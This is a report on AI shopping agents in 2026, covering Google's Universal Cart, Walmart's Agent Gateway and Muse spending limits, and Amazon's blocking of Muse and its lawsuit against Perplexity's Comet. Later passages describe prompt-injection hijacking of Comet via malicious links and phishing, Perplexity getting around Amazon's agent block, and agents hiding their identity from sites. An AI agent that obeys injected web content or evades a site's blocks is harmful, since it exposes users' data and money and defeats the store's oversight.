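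Google's Universal Cart, announced in Ganapathy's *An intelligent new shopping cart* (2026), came to Search and the Gemini app in the US on 15 October. The cart holds products from several retailers. It alerts the shopper when a price drops or an item comes back into stock, finds promo codes and suggests which saved card to use, according to Constantin's *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (2026). Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and some Shopify sellers took part.

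Google had first shown the cart in May. In the demonstration, a user collected parts for a custom PC from several stores, and the cart warned them if the processor wouldn't work with the motherboard, according to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*. Google had planned to launch the cart in the US that summer, but it arrived in the autumn without the promised versions for YouTube and Gmail (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*).

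Each store in the cart remains a separate seller, so someone who buys running shoes from Nike and a lipstick from Sephora has two orders, each covered by that store's return policy.

Google launched checkout in Canada on 4 November with lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and selected Shopify merchants, and called the feature "direct checkout." *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (Toneguzzi, 2026) and *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) describe a feature that matches the one Americans had been using since February, and neither mentions Universal Cart.

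*Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026), published on 1 December, describes new wording on a Google help page that added Australia and India. The old wording already covered American retailers, although the headline makes the US sound like a new addition. The article also states that Google had launched the checkout earlier in the year. An archived copy of the page from 6 October still had the old text, so Google could have made the change at any time in the following eight weeks.

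Even the new wording is inconsistent. One sentence lists retailers in the US, Australia and India, while another adds eligible merchants in Canada and the UK. Google's help page for retailers covers the US, Canada and Australia, but not India or the UK. Availability is therefore fairly certain in Australia and likely in India. It is unclear whether anyone in the UK could buy this way by early December.

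| When (2026) | Country | What shoppers could use |
|---|---|---|
| February | US | Checkout in AI Mode and Gemini |
| By 6 May | US | The same checkout in ordinary search results, for a few retailers |
| 15 October | US | Universal Cart in Search and Gemini |
| 4 November | Canada | Checkout in AI Mode and Gemini |
| Reported 1 December | Australia, India | Checkout in AI Mode |

### More Canadian stores in 2027, and no date for the EU

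Most Canadian retailers will have to wait until 2027 to offer the checkout. Google plans a simpler way to connect through Merchant Center, where retailers manage their Google product listings. Retailers could then turn on the checkout from their own accounts, Quintet reported. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* describes a section where they can set up the connection, try it on test orders and have it validated. Google was already rolling this section out gradually in the US, with Canada and Australia to follow in early 2027.

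Google has given no date for launching the checkout in the EU. Its May roadmap listed Canada and Australia as the next countries, with the UK to come later, and didn't mention the EU. Constantin argues that Google left the EU out deliberately. In July, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest technology companies treat their rivals. Of that, €460 million was for favoring Google's own services in search results, including shopping results. A Google cart inside Google's search results could draw the same complaint.

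That guess is reasonable, but Google published the roadmap two months before the fine, so the fine itself can't have been the reason, although the Commission's case was already well under way. The roadmap also left out most of the world, including India, yet India appeared on the help page by December.

### Compared with an agent that visits the store

In November 2025, Google also began letting US shoppers track an item's price and have an AI agent buy it on the merchant's own site once the price fell within their budget. Google limited this to eligible merchants, according to its *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*. On its help page, Google still treats the feature as separate from the UCP checkout.

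A browsing agent's main advantage is that it can visit almost any online store. If the cheapest brass lamp is at a small Vermont shop that doesn't support UCP, an OpenAI dot can at least try to buy it there, but Google's checkout can't. At launch in Canada, Google's checkout covered three named retailers and an unspecified number of Shopify merchants. Some goods are excluded even at participating stores. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, these include products that require an ID check, such as alcohol and tobacco.

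In return, far less can go wrong at the stores that have joined. Google sends its request to an interface the retailer built for it, so it doesn't have to get past a bot filter. The fraud check is also easier because Google can pass on the shopper's own IP address, whereas a dot shops from a cloud computer.

Google's software also doesn't have to interpret web pages. If the medium sweater has sold out, the retailer's reply contains a standard code for "out of stock." If a box of cookies contains tree nuts, the retailer can attach a warning that Google must show beside the product. A browsing agent might read the same warning on the store's page but leave it out when it asks the user to approve the purchase.

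The frozen payment page, which could lead a dot to buy a second lamp, is also a smaller problem here because Google can ask the retailer for the current state of the session. If the session is complete, the order went through and Google doesn't need to try again.

Other AI companies can use UCP, but a small company's agent can follow the standard correctly and still be unable to complete a purchase at some stores. Someone building a shopping agent described this problem on Shopify's developer forum, in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*. Some Shopify stores rejected the agent's final request and returned a link to their own checkout pages, where the user would have to pay. The developer compared several stores' UCP profiles and found no difference that explained which stores would accept the order, so Shopify or its merchants were evidently applying a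 rule that isn't in the profiles.

### What retailers gain and what they fear to lose

Wayfair helped shape UCP and has been among its strongest supporters. Its chief technology officer, Fiona Tan, called the protocol "an open, agent-ready foundation for the future of commerce" in a statement that Retail TouchPoints published. Wayfair later took orders through UCP.

Google tells other retailers that shoppers abandon fewer carts when they don't have to move between tabs, apps and stores. That is plausible, but Walmart's shoppers bought far less often inside ChatGPT than on Walmart's own website. Walmart joined Universal Cart anyway, which suggests that it blamed the design of Instant Checkout more than the idea of selling inside a chatbot.

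UCP fixes several faults that retailers found in Instant Checkout. A cart can hold more than one item, the store supplies current prices, and the retailer can accept discount codes. According to The Next Web, an update in March 2026 let shoppers link their store accounts to keep their loyalty benefits.

Shoppers can pay with Google Pay or transfer their items to the merchant's site and finish the purchase there, according to Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026). PPC Land saw the transfer as a way to preserve the store's relationship with customers who want to use loyalty points or coupons. Southern (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, describes the transfer as one-way, so items added on the merchant's site presumably won't appear in the Google cart.

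Google's support for loyalty programs was less developed in Canada. Google said at the launch that it would work with retailers over the coming months on features such as applying rewards at checkout. The delay matters most to Shoppers Drug Mart, whose customers collect points in PC Optimum, one of the country's largest loyalty programs. Someone with $50 in points has a good reason to use the store's own checkout instead.

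Retailers' fears about customer data are partly justified. A store that completes a sale through Google gets the buyer's name, email address, phone number and street address, about what it would get from a guest checkout on its own site. But until the shopper presses "Pay with GPay," the store knows only what is in the cart and roughly where the shopper lives. If the Montreal shopper changes their mind before paying, Simons can't email them a reminder or a 10 percent discount.

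Google knows who the shopper is and what they left in the cart. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) makes this its main point about the cart, which changes where shopping data is stored and how advertisers can reach people who abandon a purchase. A retailer that used to send these shoppers a cheap email may now have to buy an ad from Google to reach them.

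As with Instant Checkout, a store also loses the chance to suggest other products or sign the shopper up for a loyalty card, unless the shopper transfers the cart to the store's site.

Retailers also can't tell how Google decides which of them to show. Rijo noted at the October launch that Google hadn't disclosed how it ranks products in the cart or what merchants pay. OpenAI had been more open about both with Instant Checkout. In May, the "Buy" button seemed to appear only on free listings, not on ads. But that month Google also began tying UCP to advertising. According to PPC Land, brands that had connected to UCP could show shoppers exclusive promotions in an ad format called Direct Offers. A store that stays out of UCP may therefore give up a way to advertise as well as a way to take payment.

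Retailers that connect through Merchant Center get an analytics page for their UCP checkouts. The page can help them see where shoppers drop out between "Buy" and payment, but it doesn't cover shoppers to whom Google never showed the store.

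## How Walmart lets outside agents in, with spending limits

Walmart sells through Google's Universal Cart, but Google decides how that cart works. In October 2026, Walmart announced a way for other companies' agents to shop at Walmart's store under Walmart's rules. A customer can let an agent such as Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, search Walmart's products and pay with a card saved in the customer's Walmart account. The customer either approves each order or lets the agent buy without approval up to a limit, such as $50.

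Walmart announced its tools for outside AI agents on 21 October in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). Agents connect through the Agent Gateway, which is separate from the website that people use. An Agent Profile holds one agent's permissions and orders within a customer's account. Walmart also published terms that agents must follow at Walmart and at Sam's Club, its membership warehouse chain. Anyone with a Walmart account can use the tools without a Walmart+ membership, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

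### Why Walmart wanted a separate entrance

Before these changes, an agent that shopped at Walmart signed in as the customer. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Walmart saw two problems with this. The order history didn't separate the agent's orders from the customer's, so a customer who found a $45 order of cat food couldn't tell who had placed it. Agents also had to click through pages designed for people, which Walmart called "slow and error-prone," and they could get stuck.

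The claim about errors is believable because QAwerk's tests had recently found problems, some of which a direct connection to the store's systems should prevent.

Walmart also has a commercial reason to prefer that agents use its Gateway, which gives it some influence over what customers see. An agent browsing the website can read any page, but one using the Gateway finds products through Sparky, Walmart's own shopping assistant. In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, Walmart's Daniel Danker called outside agents "a growth opportunity." He argued that Walmart often appears in Gemini and ChatGPT because of its range, prices and delivery speed, and that it had chosen to have Google's and OpenAI's agents work with its own.

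Walmart had tried this approach with Gemini earlier in the year. Walmart (2026) said that when customers linked their accounts, it would suggest extra items based on their online and in-store purchases and add the order to anything already in their Walmart cart. Instant Checkout had not given stores these ways to sell more.

In 2025 Hari Vasudev, the chief technology officer of Walmart's US business, published a plan for a future in which personal agents shop for consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Embraces Agentic AI in New Era of Retail*. Walmart was still cautious about demand in October 2026, when it said that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone." David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, called the process "experimental" in a note that KSL carried, but he thought support from top managers was turning it "into a real thing."

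### From a request to an order

The Gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services (Sunil, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*). If a customer asks Muse for a 55-inch TV that can arrive by Friday, Muse passes the request to Walmart's systems, which return matching products. Once the customer or Muse chooses one, Muse can add it to the cart and place the order, if its permissions allow.

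Walmart has to admit an agent before the agent can do any of this. The Gateway opened as a beta for companies and developers, and EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes access as limited and invitation-only. The customer then has to link the agent to their account, so Walmart knows which agent is shopping and for whom.

With the Gateway, a small developer learns at the start whether Walmart will let its agent in. Google's UCP looks more open, but a store may still turn the agent away at the last step.

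The Gateway covers Walmart's own websites and its marketplace, where independent businesses sell alongside Walmart, according to MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026). A customer who lets an agent buy on its own could therefore receive something from a seller they have never heard of.

The Gateway's main weakness is that outsiders can't see how it ranks products. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it orders the list. Walmart also ranks the search results on its website, but a person searching there can re-sort them by price or keep scrolling. If Walmart sends Muse five TVs, Muse can only pick the best of the five, and the customer may see just one.

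Advertising could make this worse. Vasudev's 2025 plan included advertising strategies aimed at agents. If brands could pay for a place on the list, a customer would need to know that before trusting Muse's recommendation.

### Setting up a profile

KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* describes the steps, based on the Walmart instructions that The Verge published. After the customer asks for the TV, Muse sends them to Walmart to sign in and then back to the conversation. The first time they add something to the cart, they set up the Agent Profile, including a spending limit. They then pay in the conversation with a card saved in their Walmart account. Prices are the same as on Walmart.com, and Walmart's return policy applies.

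The customer signs in with Walmart, so Muse shouldn't need their password. An agent with the password could do anything the customer can, and the only sure way to shut it out would be to change the password.

Walmart requires the customer's approval for every purchase unless the customer chooses otherwise. KBY Technologies considers this default the most important of Walmart's choices. It matters because many people will tap through the set-up without reading it and end up with the safer setting.

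Orders that Muse places appear under its profile, separate from the customer's own orders. A customer who later adds another agent can tell the two agents' orders apart. But each profile has its own spending limit, so two agents with $50 limits could spend $100 in total.

The customer can revoke an agent's access or delete its profile at any time. That stops the agent from placing new orders, but it presumably doesn't cancel orders already on their way. Walmart said in January that it could deliver some items from its stores in as little as 30 minutes, so an unwanted grocery order may arrive before the customer notices it.

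### How a $50 limit works

Suppose a customer lets Muse restock the kitchen with a limit of $50, and Muse orders $32 of groceries. Because the order is under the limit, it normally goes through without the customer doing anything. However, Walmart has reserved the right to ask for another confirmation anyway, according to EconoTimes.

The next order comes to $64. Muse can't place it alone, and Walmart presumably asks the customer to approve it.

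It is harder to predict what would happen with several small orders in a row. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples of limits but, as Rijo noted, did not say whether a limit applies per order, per day or per month. The table shows how much the outcome would differ under each rule if Muse had spent nothing beforehand and Walmart asked for no extra confirmation.

| What Muse tries to buy | $50 per order | $50 per day | $50 per month |
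|---|---|---|---|
| One order of $32 | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
| One order of $64 | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Four orders of $30 on one day | All go through ($120) | Only one goes through | Only one goes through |
| Four orders of $30 on four days of the same month | All go through ($120) | All go through ($120) | Only one goes through |

Under a per-order rule, an agent could also split the $64 order into two $32 orders without asking for approval. This could happen by accident, for example if the agent ordered the milk on Monday but left out the coffee until Tuesday.

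Walmart compared a profile to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card," which weakly suggests that the limit is cumulative, since limits for an extra cardholder usually cover a billing period. But the comparison also fits a per-order limit well enough, so a cautious customer should assume that a $50 limit applies to each order separately.

It is also unclear whether taxes and fees count toward the limit. Walmart promised to show any fees before the purchase, but $47 of groceries with a $6 delivery charge comes to $53, which could put the order over the limit.

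Walmart checks the order amount itself, which gives its limit one advantage over those OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet. A mistake in Meta's software shouldn't be enough to get a $64 order past a $50 limit. OpenAI would probably have to enforce some of its limits, such as a restriction to home goods, on its own agents.

### What the agent can see

Agents never receive the customer's card number, so someone who broke into Muse would not find one to use at another shop. Agents don't need a payment token either, because Walmart already has the card on file and can charge it when the agent places an order.

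Agents also can't add a payment method or switch to a different one. ChatGPT Wallet works by giving the store a new card number, so it's hard to see how a dot could use it at Walmart. Unless Walmart makes an exception, a dot shopping there would have to pay with the card the customer has saved at Walmart.

Past orders are more complicated, because an agent that knows nothing about the customer isn't much use for groceries. Walmart searches the order history itself and gives the agent only the result. For example, if the customer always gets sourdough, Walmart can point the agent to that loaf "without sharing the customer's broader shopping history," as Sunil quotes it.

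This keeps the customer from handing over years of purchase history at once, but the agent still gets some information with each request. Looking up a household's usual bread, diapers, cat food and allergy pills reveals a fair amount about who lives there.

Once information leaves Walmart for an outside agent, the agent's privacy policy applies instead of Walmart's. Meta handles what the customer types into Muse. As KBY Technologies points out, a spending limit protects the customer's money but not their data.

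### What the terms require

Under Walmart's terms, agents may use only the information that a task needs and the customer has allowed. Agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends," according to The Verge's report, which Sunil quotes. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules.

Walmart can design its system to enforce some of this whatever the agent tries to do. The system can withhold card numbers from the agent, refuse to change the payment method and hold any order over the spending limit.

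The rule about the shopper's intentions is much harder to enforce. If a customer tells Muse to get "something nice for dinner" and Muse orders $48 of steak, Walmart can see the steak and the $50 limit but not the conversation, which took place in Meta's app. It would probably learn of the problem only if the customer complained. The rule may be more useful after repeated complaints, when it gives Walmart grounds to remove an agent that keeps getting orders wrong.

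Walmart says customers can use its normal returns process for a single bad order, even if the agent did not act as intended. But this leaves open which company should bear the cost.

The terms also address the fear that stores will charge agents more or use what they know about a customer to raise the price. Walmart uses the slogan "We price products, not people" and says agents will see the same prices as human shoppers.

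### Muse arrives just before Black Friday

On 21 October Walmart promised to launch Agent Profiles "in the next month." It launched them on 23 November, two days late but before Black Friday on the 27th.

Reports of the launch date differ by a day. According to KBY Technologies, The Verge reported on 23 November that Walmart had first told it the launch was delayed until the 24th, then said it would go ahead on the 23rd after all. Walmart's press release, which Targeted News Service republished, is dated 24 November and says customers could use Muse to shop its Black Friday deals "starting today." By 25 November the service was live, and Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping* explained how it worked.

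Muse was the only agent that could use the Gateway at launch. Walmart called it "just the beginning" and said other agents were coming. In October, Reuters had named ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of assistants the Gateway was meant for, but neither was part of the November launch. ChatGPT could still sell Walmart's products through Walmart's ChatGPT app, and Gemini could do so through Google's Universal Cart.

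Muse gave Walmart a fairly large group of possible users. Meta launched it in the US and Canada in September, and The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing more than 10 million downloads by 21 October. Many of those people probably never bought anything with it, but Walmart's arrangement was free to use, whereas ChatGPT Wallet was still only for Pro subscribers on Black Friday.

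The first week fell at a time when deals sell out quickly, which gives shoppers a reason to let an agent buy without waiting for approval. Fake discounts are also most common then. KBY Technologies advised people to keep approvals on and wanted Walmart to publish figures on how often agents make mistakes.

### Could Claude Duet use it?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a preview of an agent called Claude Duet on the same day as Walmart's announcement. Duet works in the background across the apps a user has connected and can buy things online with the user's approval. The Straits Times reported the two launches together but did not link them. Duet was not part of the Gateway's launch in November, and there is no evidence that it could use the Gateway by early December.

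The technical obstacle looks small, because Anthropic created MCP, the standard that the Gateway uses. Duet would still need an invitation from Walmart.

Duet's approach would fit Walmart's default setting, since both require the user to approve a purchase. If the two companies didn't coordinate, a customer might have to approve the same groceries twice. Even with a $50 limit at Walmart, Duet could keep asking for approval when Walmart no longer required it.

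### Home Depot asks agents to identify themselves

Home Depot's position is simpler. Angie Brown, its chief information officer, said it will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). In late October, Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should identify itself and its customers.

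An agent can already prove its own identity by signing its requests, and OpenAI asks stores to accept signed requests from its dots. Identifying the customer takes more than that signature. If a dot orders a $400 drill, the signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's software, but Home Depot also wants to know which customer the order is for. It could then check the order against that customer's account and history, which should make fraud easier to spot.

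Walmart gets both answers when the customer signs in and links the agent, and it then adds a spending limit and a separate list of orders. Home Depot's rule covers only access, so a customer who wanted to cap an agent's spending there would have to use controls in the agent itself or on the card.

Muse is an awkward test of Home Depot's rule because Amazon blocked Muse in September, partly because the agent didn't identify itself. If Meta agrees to identify Muse and its users to Home Depot, Meta will find it harder to explain why it can't do the same elsewhere.

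Smaller retailers may find either model hard to copy. A PYMNTS Intelligence report found that only 15 percent of merchants had product data ready for agents to read. In another, 80 percent of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. Walmart can afford to build its own system for letting agents in, and it has enough customers to make Meta want to use that system. A hardware store with two branches will probably have to accept whatever terms its software provider and the AI companies agree on.

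## How and why Amazon and others shut agents out

Home Depot wants agents to identify themselves before they shop. Amazon went further and asked Meta to keep its Muse agent out of Amazon's store. When Meta refused, Amazon blocked Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026.

### From launch to block in twelve days

On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, an agent that runs errands such as booking travel, sending emails and shopping. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on its own computer in the cloud. It has a web browser there, so it can open a store's site and fill in forms without any agreement with the store. It can pay with a one-time card number from Stripe's Link, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Amazon requires customers to sign in to buy, so Muse also needs access to the customer's account there.

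Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. It is unclear when this happened. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block late on Sunday 20 September, and Amazon later told Bloomberg that the block had begun that evening.

People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a popup warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use," according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon addressed the warning to its customers, who had agreed to those conditions, and not to Meta. An appeals court had ruled the month before that Amazon could still use contracts with its customers to control access to its store.

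Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, said that apps offering to buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a travel agency sells tickets under its own name, whereas Muse signs in to the customer's account and orders for them, much as a relative might if asked.

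There was no sign by early December that Amazon had let Meta's Muse back in. Amazon doesn't allow any outside agent to enter its store or buy there, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). In late September, Amazon was working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November, CNBC reported that Amazon was stopping agents from buying on its platform.

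### Amazon's charges and Meta's answer

Amazon made five complaints about Muse, three to GeekWire and the last two to Business Insider. Meta didn't respond to either outlet or to Bloomberg. Its only answer is in the launch announcement, which it published before the block.

| Amazon's charge | Meta's answer | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing | None | Yes, by sending Muse to a test website and recording what it transmits |
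| Muse appears to capture and store login details | They go into secure storage, and Muse uses them without seeing them | Partly. Meta confirms the storage, but only an audit could show what Muse can see |
| Meta never said that Muse would use the store | None | Only if one of the companies released its correspondence |
| Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts | None | Not easily, because the evidence is in Amazon's and Meta's own records |
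| Muse bypasses personalized shopping pages | None | Yes, by comparing what Muse suggests with what the same customer sees on Amazon |

Meta has addressed only the charge about login details. Amazon complains that Muse stores passwords, and Meta agrees that they are stored on Muse's cloud computer, although TechSpot thought that the two companies' accounts partly contradicted each other. Meta adds that the AI model can't read the passwords, even when the customer types one into Muse's browser.

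If that is true, a malicious web page that tricks Muse into revealing whatever it knows can't get a password, because Muse has never seen one. The page could still trick Muse into ordering something, because the agent is already signed in. Meta says a second agent, Sentinel, guards against this by checking everything Muse sends to the internet and asking the user for permission when needed.

Meta's answer does less to address Amazon's other worry, that its customers' passwords are now stored on computers Amazon doesn't control. An attacker who broke into Meta's storage might be able to sign in to many Amazon accounts, and Amazon would have to deal with the fraud.

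The charge about identity would be the easiest to settle, because someone with a small website could ask Muse to visit it and then read the site's log. The test wouldn't prove that Muse behaves the same way at Amazon, but Meta would have little reason to program it differently for one store.

The lack of notice matters least now, since Amazon knew about Muse by the time it asked Meta to remove the store.

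### How a website tells an agent from a person

The simplest way for a website to recognize an agent is by its user-agent string, a short line of text that a browser sends with each page request. The string normally gives the browser's name and version, but an agent's string can give the agent's name instead. Nothing requires the string to be accurate, though, and a developer can make a program identify itself as Google Chrome by changing a few words.

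A signature, such as the one OpenAI's dots attach to their requests, is harder to fake. But it only helps with agents whose developers want the store to recognize them. Unsigned requests from an agent look like those from millions of ordinary browsers, which don't sign their requests.

Websites have to look for clues to detect agents that don't identify themselves. A person takes a few seconds to read a page, moves the mouse unevenly and sometimes mistypes an address, while software may open the pages for 12 lamps in ten seconds. The visitor's IP address can also help, because a request from a data center probably didn't come from a person shopping at home.

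Sites that rely on these clues miss some agents and mistake some customers for agents. An agent can slow down and imitate a person, while a customer who uses a password manager and a company's private network may look automated. A stricter filter will catch more hidden agents, but it will also turn away more paying customers.

Agents that identify themselves are therefore the easiest to block, because a store can simply refuse them all. This gives the companies that make agents a reason not to disclose them. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the AI search company, began this way.

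### When the agent uses the customer's own browser

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the customer's own computer and works like Google Chrome, but it also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on sites such as Amazon.

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a brass reading lamp on Amazon. Comet opens the Amazon page as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction such as "click on the third lamp." Comet clicks, Amazon sends the next page, and the process repeats. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's servers never send requests directly to Amazon.

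This makes the Assistant hard to detect. Its requests come from the customer's home connection and from a browser that may already be signed in to Amazon. If the customer searched for the lamp by hand, let the Assistant compare prices and then took over to pay within a few minutes, Amazon would see one continuous visit from a regular customer. Amazon could detect the Assistant only from the user-agent string or the pattern of clicks, and Perplexity chose not to use a string that showed when the Assistant was active.

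Muse and dots should be easier to spot because they run on cloud computers. Amazon can look for visits from data centers, regardless of how the agents identify themselves.

A browser agent also makes it harder to say who is visiting the store. When a customer shops with Perplexity's agent, the customer requests the product, owns the computer and holds the Amazon account, but Perplexity's servers determine where the agent clicks. Amazon and Perplexity have been arguing in court since November 2025 about whether the visitor is the customer or Perplexity.

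### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity had clashed before over a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro". In November 2024, the feature was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which risked making returns difficult. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), says in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms.

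Amazon found Comet's agent in its store in August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify it, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block, according to Kaba. Whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's user-agent string to do this is still in dispute. On 31 October, Amazon gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. Perplexity called the demand "bullying" in a blog post, and Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November.

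Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), it called Comet's visits a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick." Under the federal act, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Amazon said its losses included the hours its staff spent detecting and blocking Comet.

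On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued, although she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a company whose service caused messages to be sent through its users' Facebook accounts. Power Ventures had carried on after Facebook told it to stop.

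The order never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

On appeal, Perplexity argued that its users were the ones visiting Amazon. Amazon replied that Perplexity could no more deny accessing the site than an arsonist could blame the postman for a mail bomb, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*.

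The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August and threw out Chesney's order. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is neither. The judges therefore had to decide whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. They decided that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity only received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions.

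Smith gave two further reasons for reading the law narrowly. The act is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal laws in favor of the accused. Also, under Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to find a lamp might have been helping Perplexity commit a crime.

The judges ruled narrowly, writing that different facts could lead to a different result and that they were not deciding whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

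Amazon asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling weakened website owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents," according to MLex (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, the day after it blocked Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relied more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could matter a great deal because the Ninth Circuit's decision depends on what Perplexity's servers do. The case had returned to the district court, and by early December there was no sign of a final ruling.

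The August ruling removed the injunction against Perplexity's Comet, but it doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in. Amazon may still detect and block Comet if its engineers are able to. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the ruling affects only agents that run on the shopper's own machine.

When Muse shops, a cloud computer that Meta provides contacts Amazon directly, so Meta can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. A court might still decide that the customer is the one visiting Amazon, through a computer that Meta lends them. As of December, there was no sign that Amazon had sued Meta.

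Relying on contract law has a drawback for Amazon because its Conditions of Use bind the people who accepted them, mostly its own customers. Amazon could presumably suspend a customer's account for using Muse, but it would then lose the customer as well as the agent. Perplexity may be more exposed to a contract claim than Meta because it once ran its own Amazon accounts.

### Security, trust and $68 billion of advertising

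Amazon says it keeps agents out to protect its customers. Its critics say it is protecting its advertising income and its own AI assistant. There is evidence for both explanations.

AI agents do pose a security risk. In the letter to Perplexity, Kaba cited reports from 2025 in which researchers hijacked Comet and stole data through it with a single click on a malicious link. In another test, Comet opened an obvious phishing email, followed the link and asked the user for their bank login. An agent tricked this way while signed in to Amazon could expose a customer's address and order history or buy things they don't want.

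Amazon had much less evidence of danger in its own store. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the attacks, and said it had since dealt with the risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith called this part of Amazon's case weak. But he was judging evidence about Comet as it stood in early 2026, so his view is of little use in judging Muse.

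Amazon argues that agents may hurt customer trust by missing the best price or the fastest delivery. Kaba's example was that Comet didn't offer the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way, which can save the customer time and save Amazon a box. This inconvenience is plausible, and Amazon also has to handle the return if a customer sends back a product the agent chose badly. But the court found the harm to Amazon's reputation too abstract, and customers who chose to use an agent might well blame the agent rather than Amazon.

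Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10 percent of its revenue, according to TechSpot, which cites Forbes. Much of its advertising depends on people looking at its pages. Someone who searches for a reading lamp sees sponsored lamps among the results, and the sellers pay for that attention. An agent that compares 40 lamps by price and reviews has no reason to prefer the sponsored ones. If it clicks on one, the seller may pay for a visit from software. Either way, sellers would have less reason to advertise.

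Perplexity argued in court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Perplexity has an interest in describing Amazon this way, and it hasn't made public any internal Amazon document showing that advertising was the reason for blocking shopping agents.

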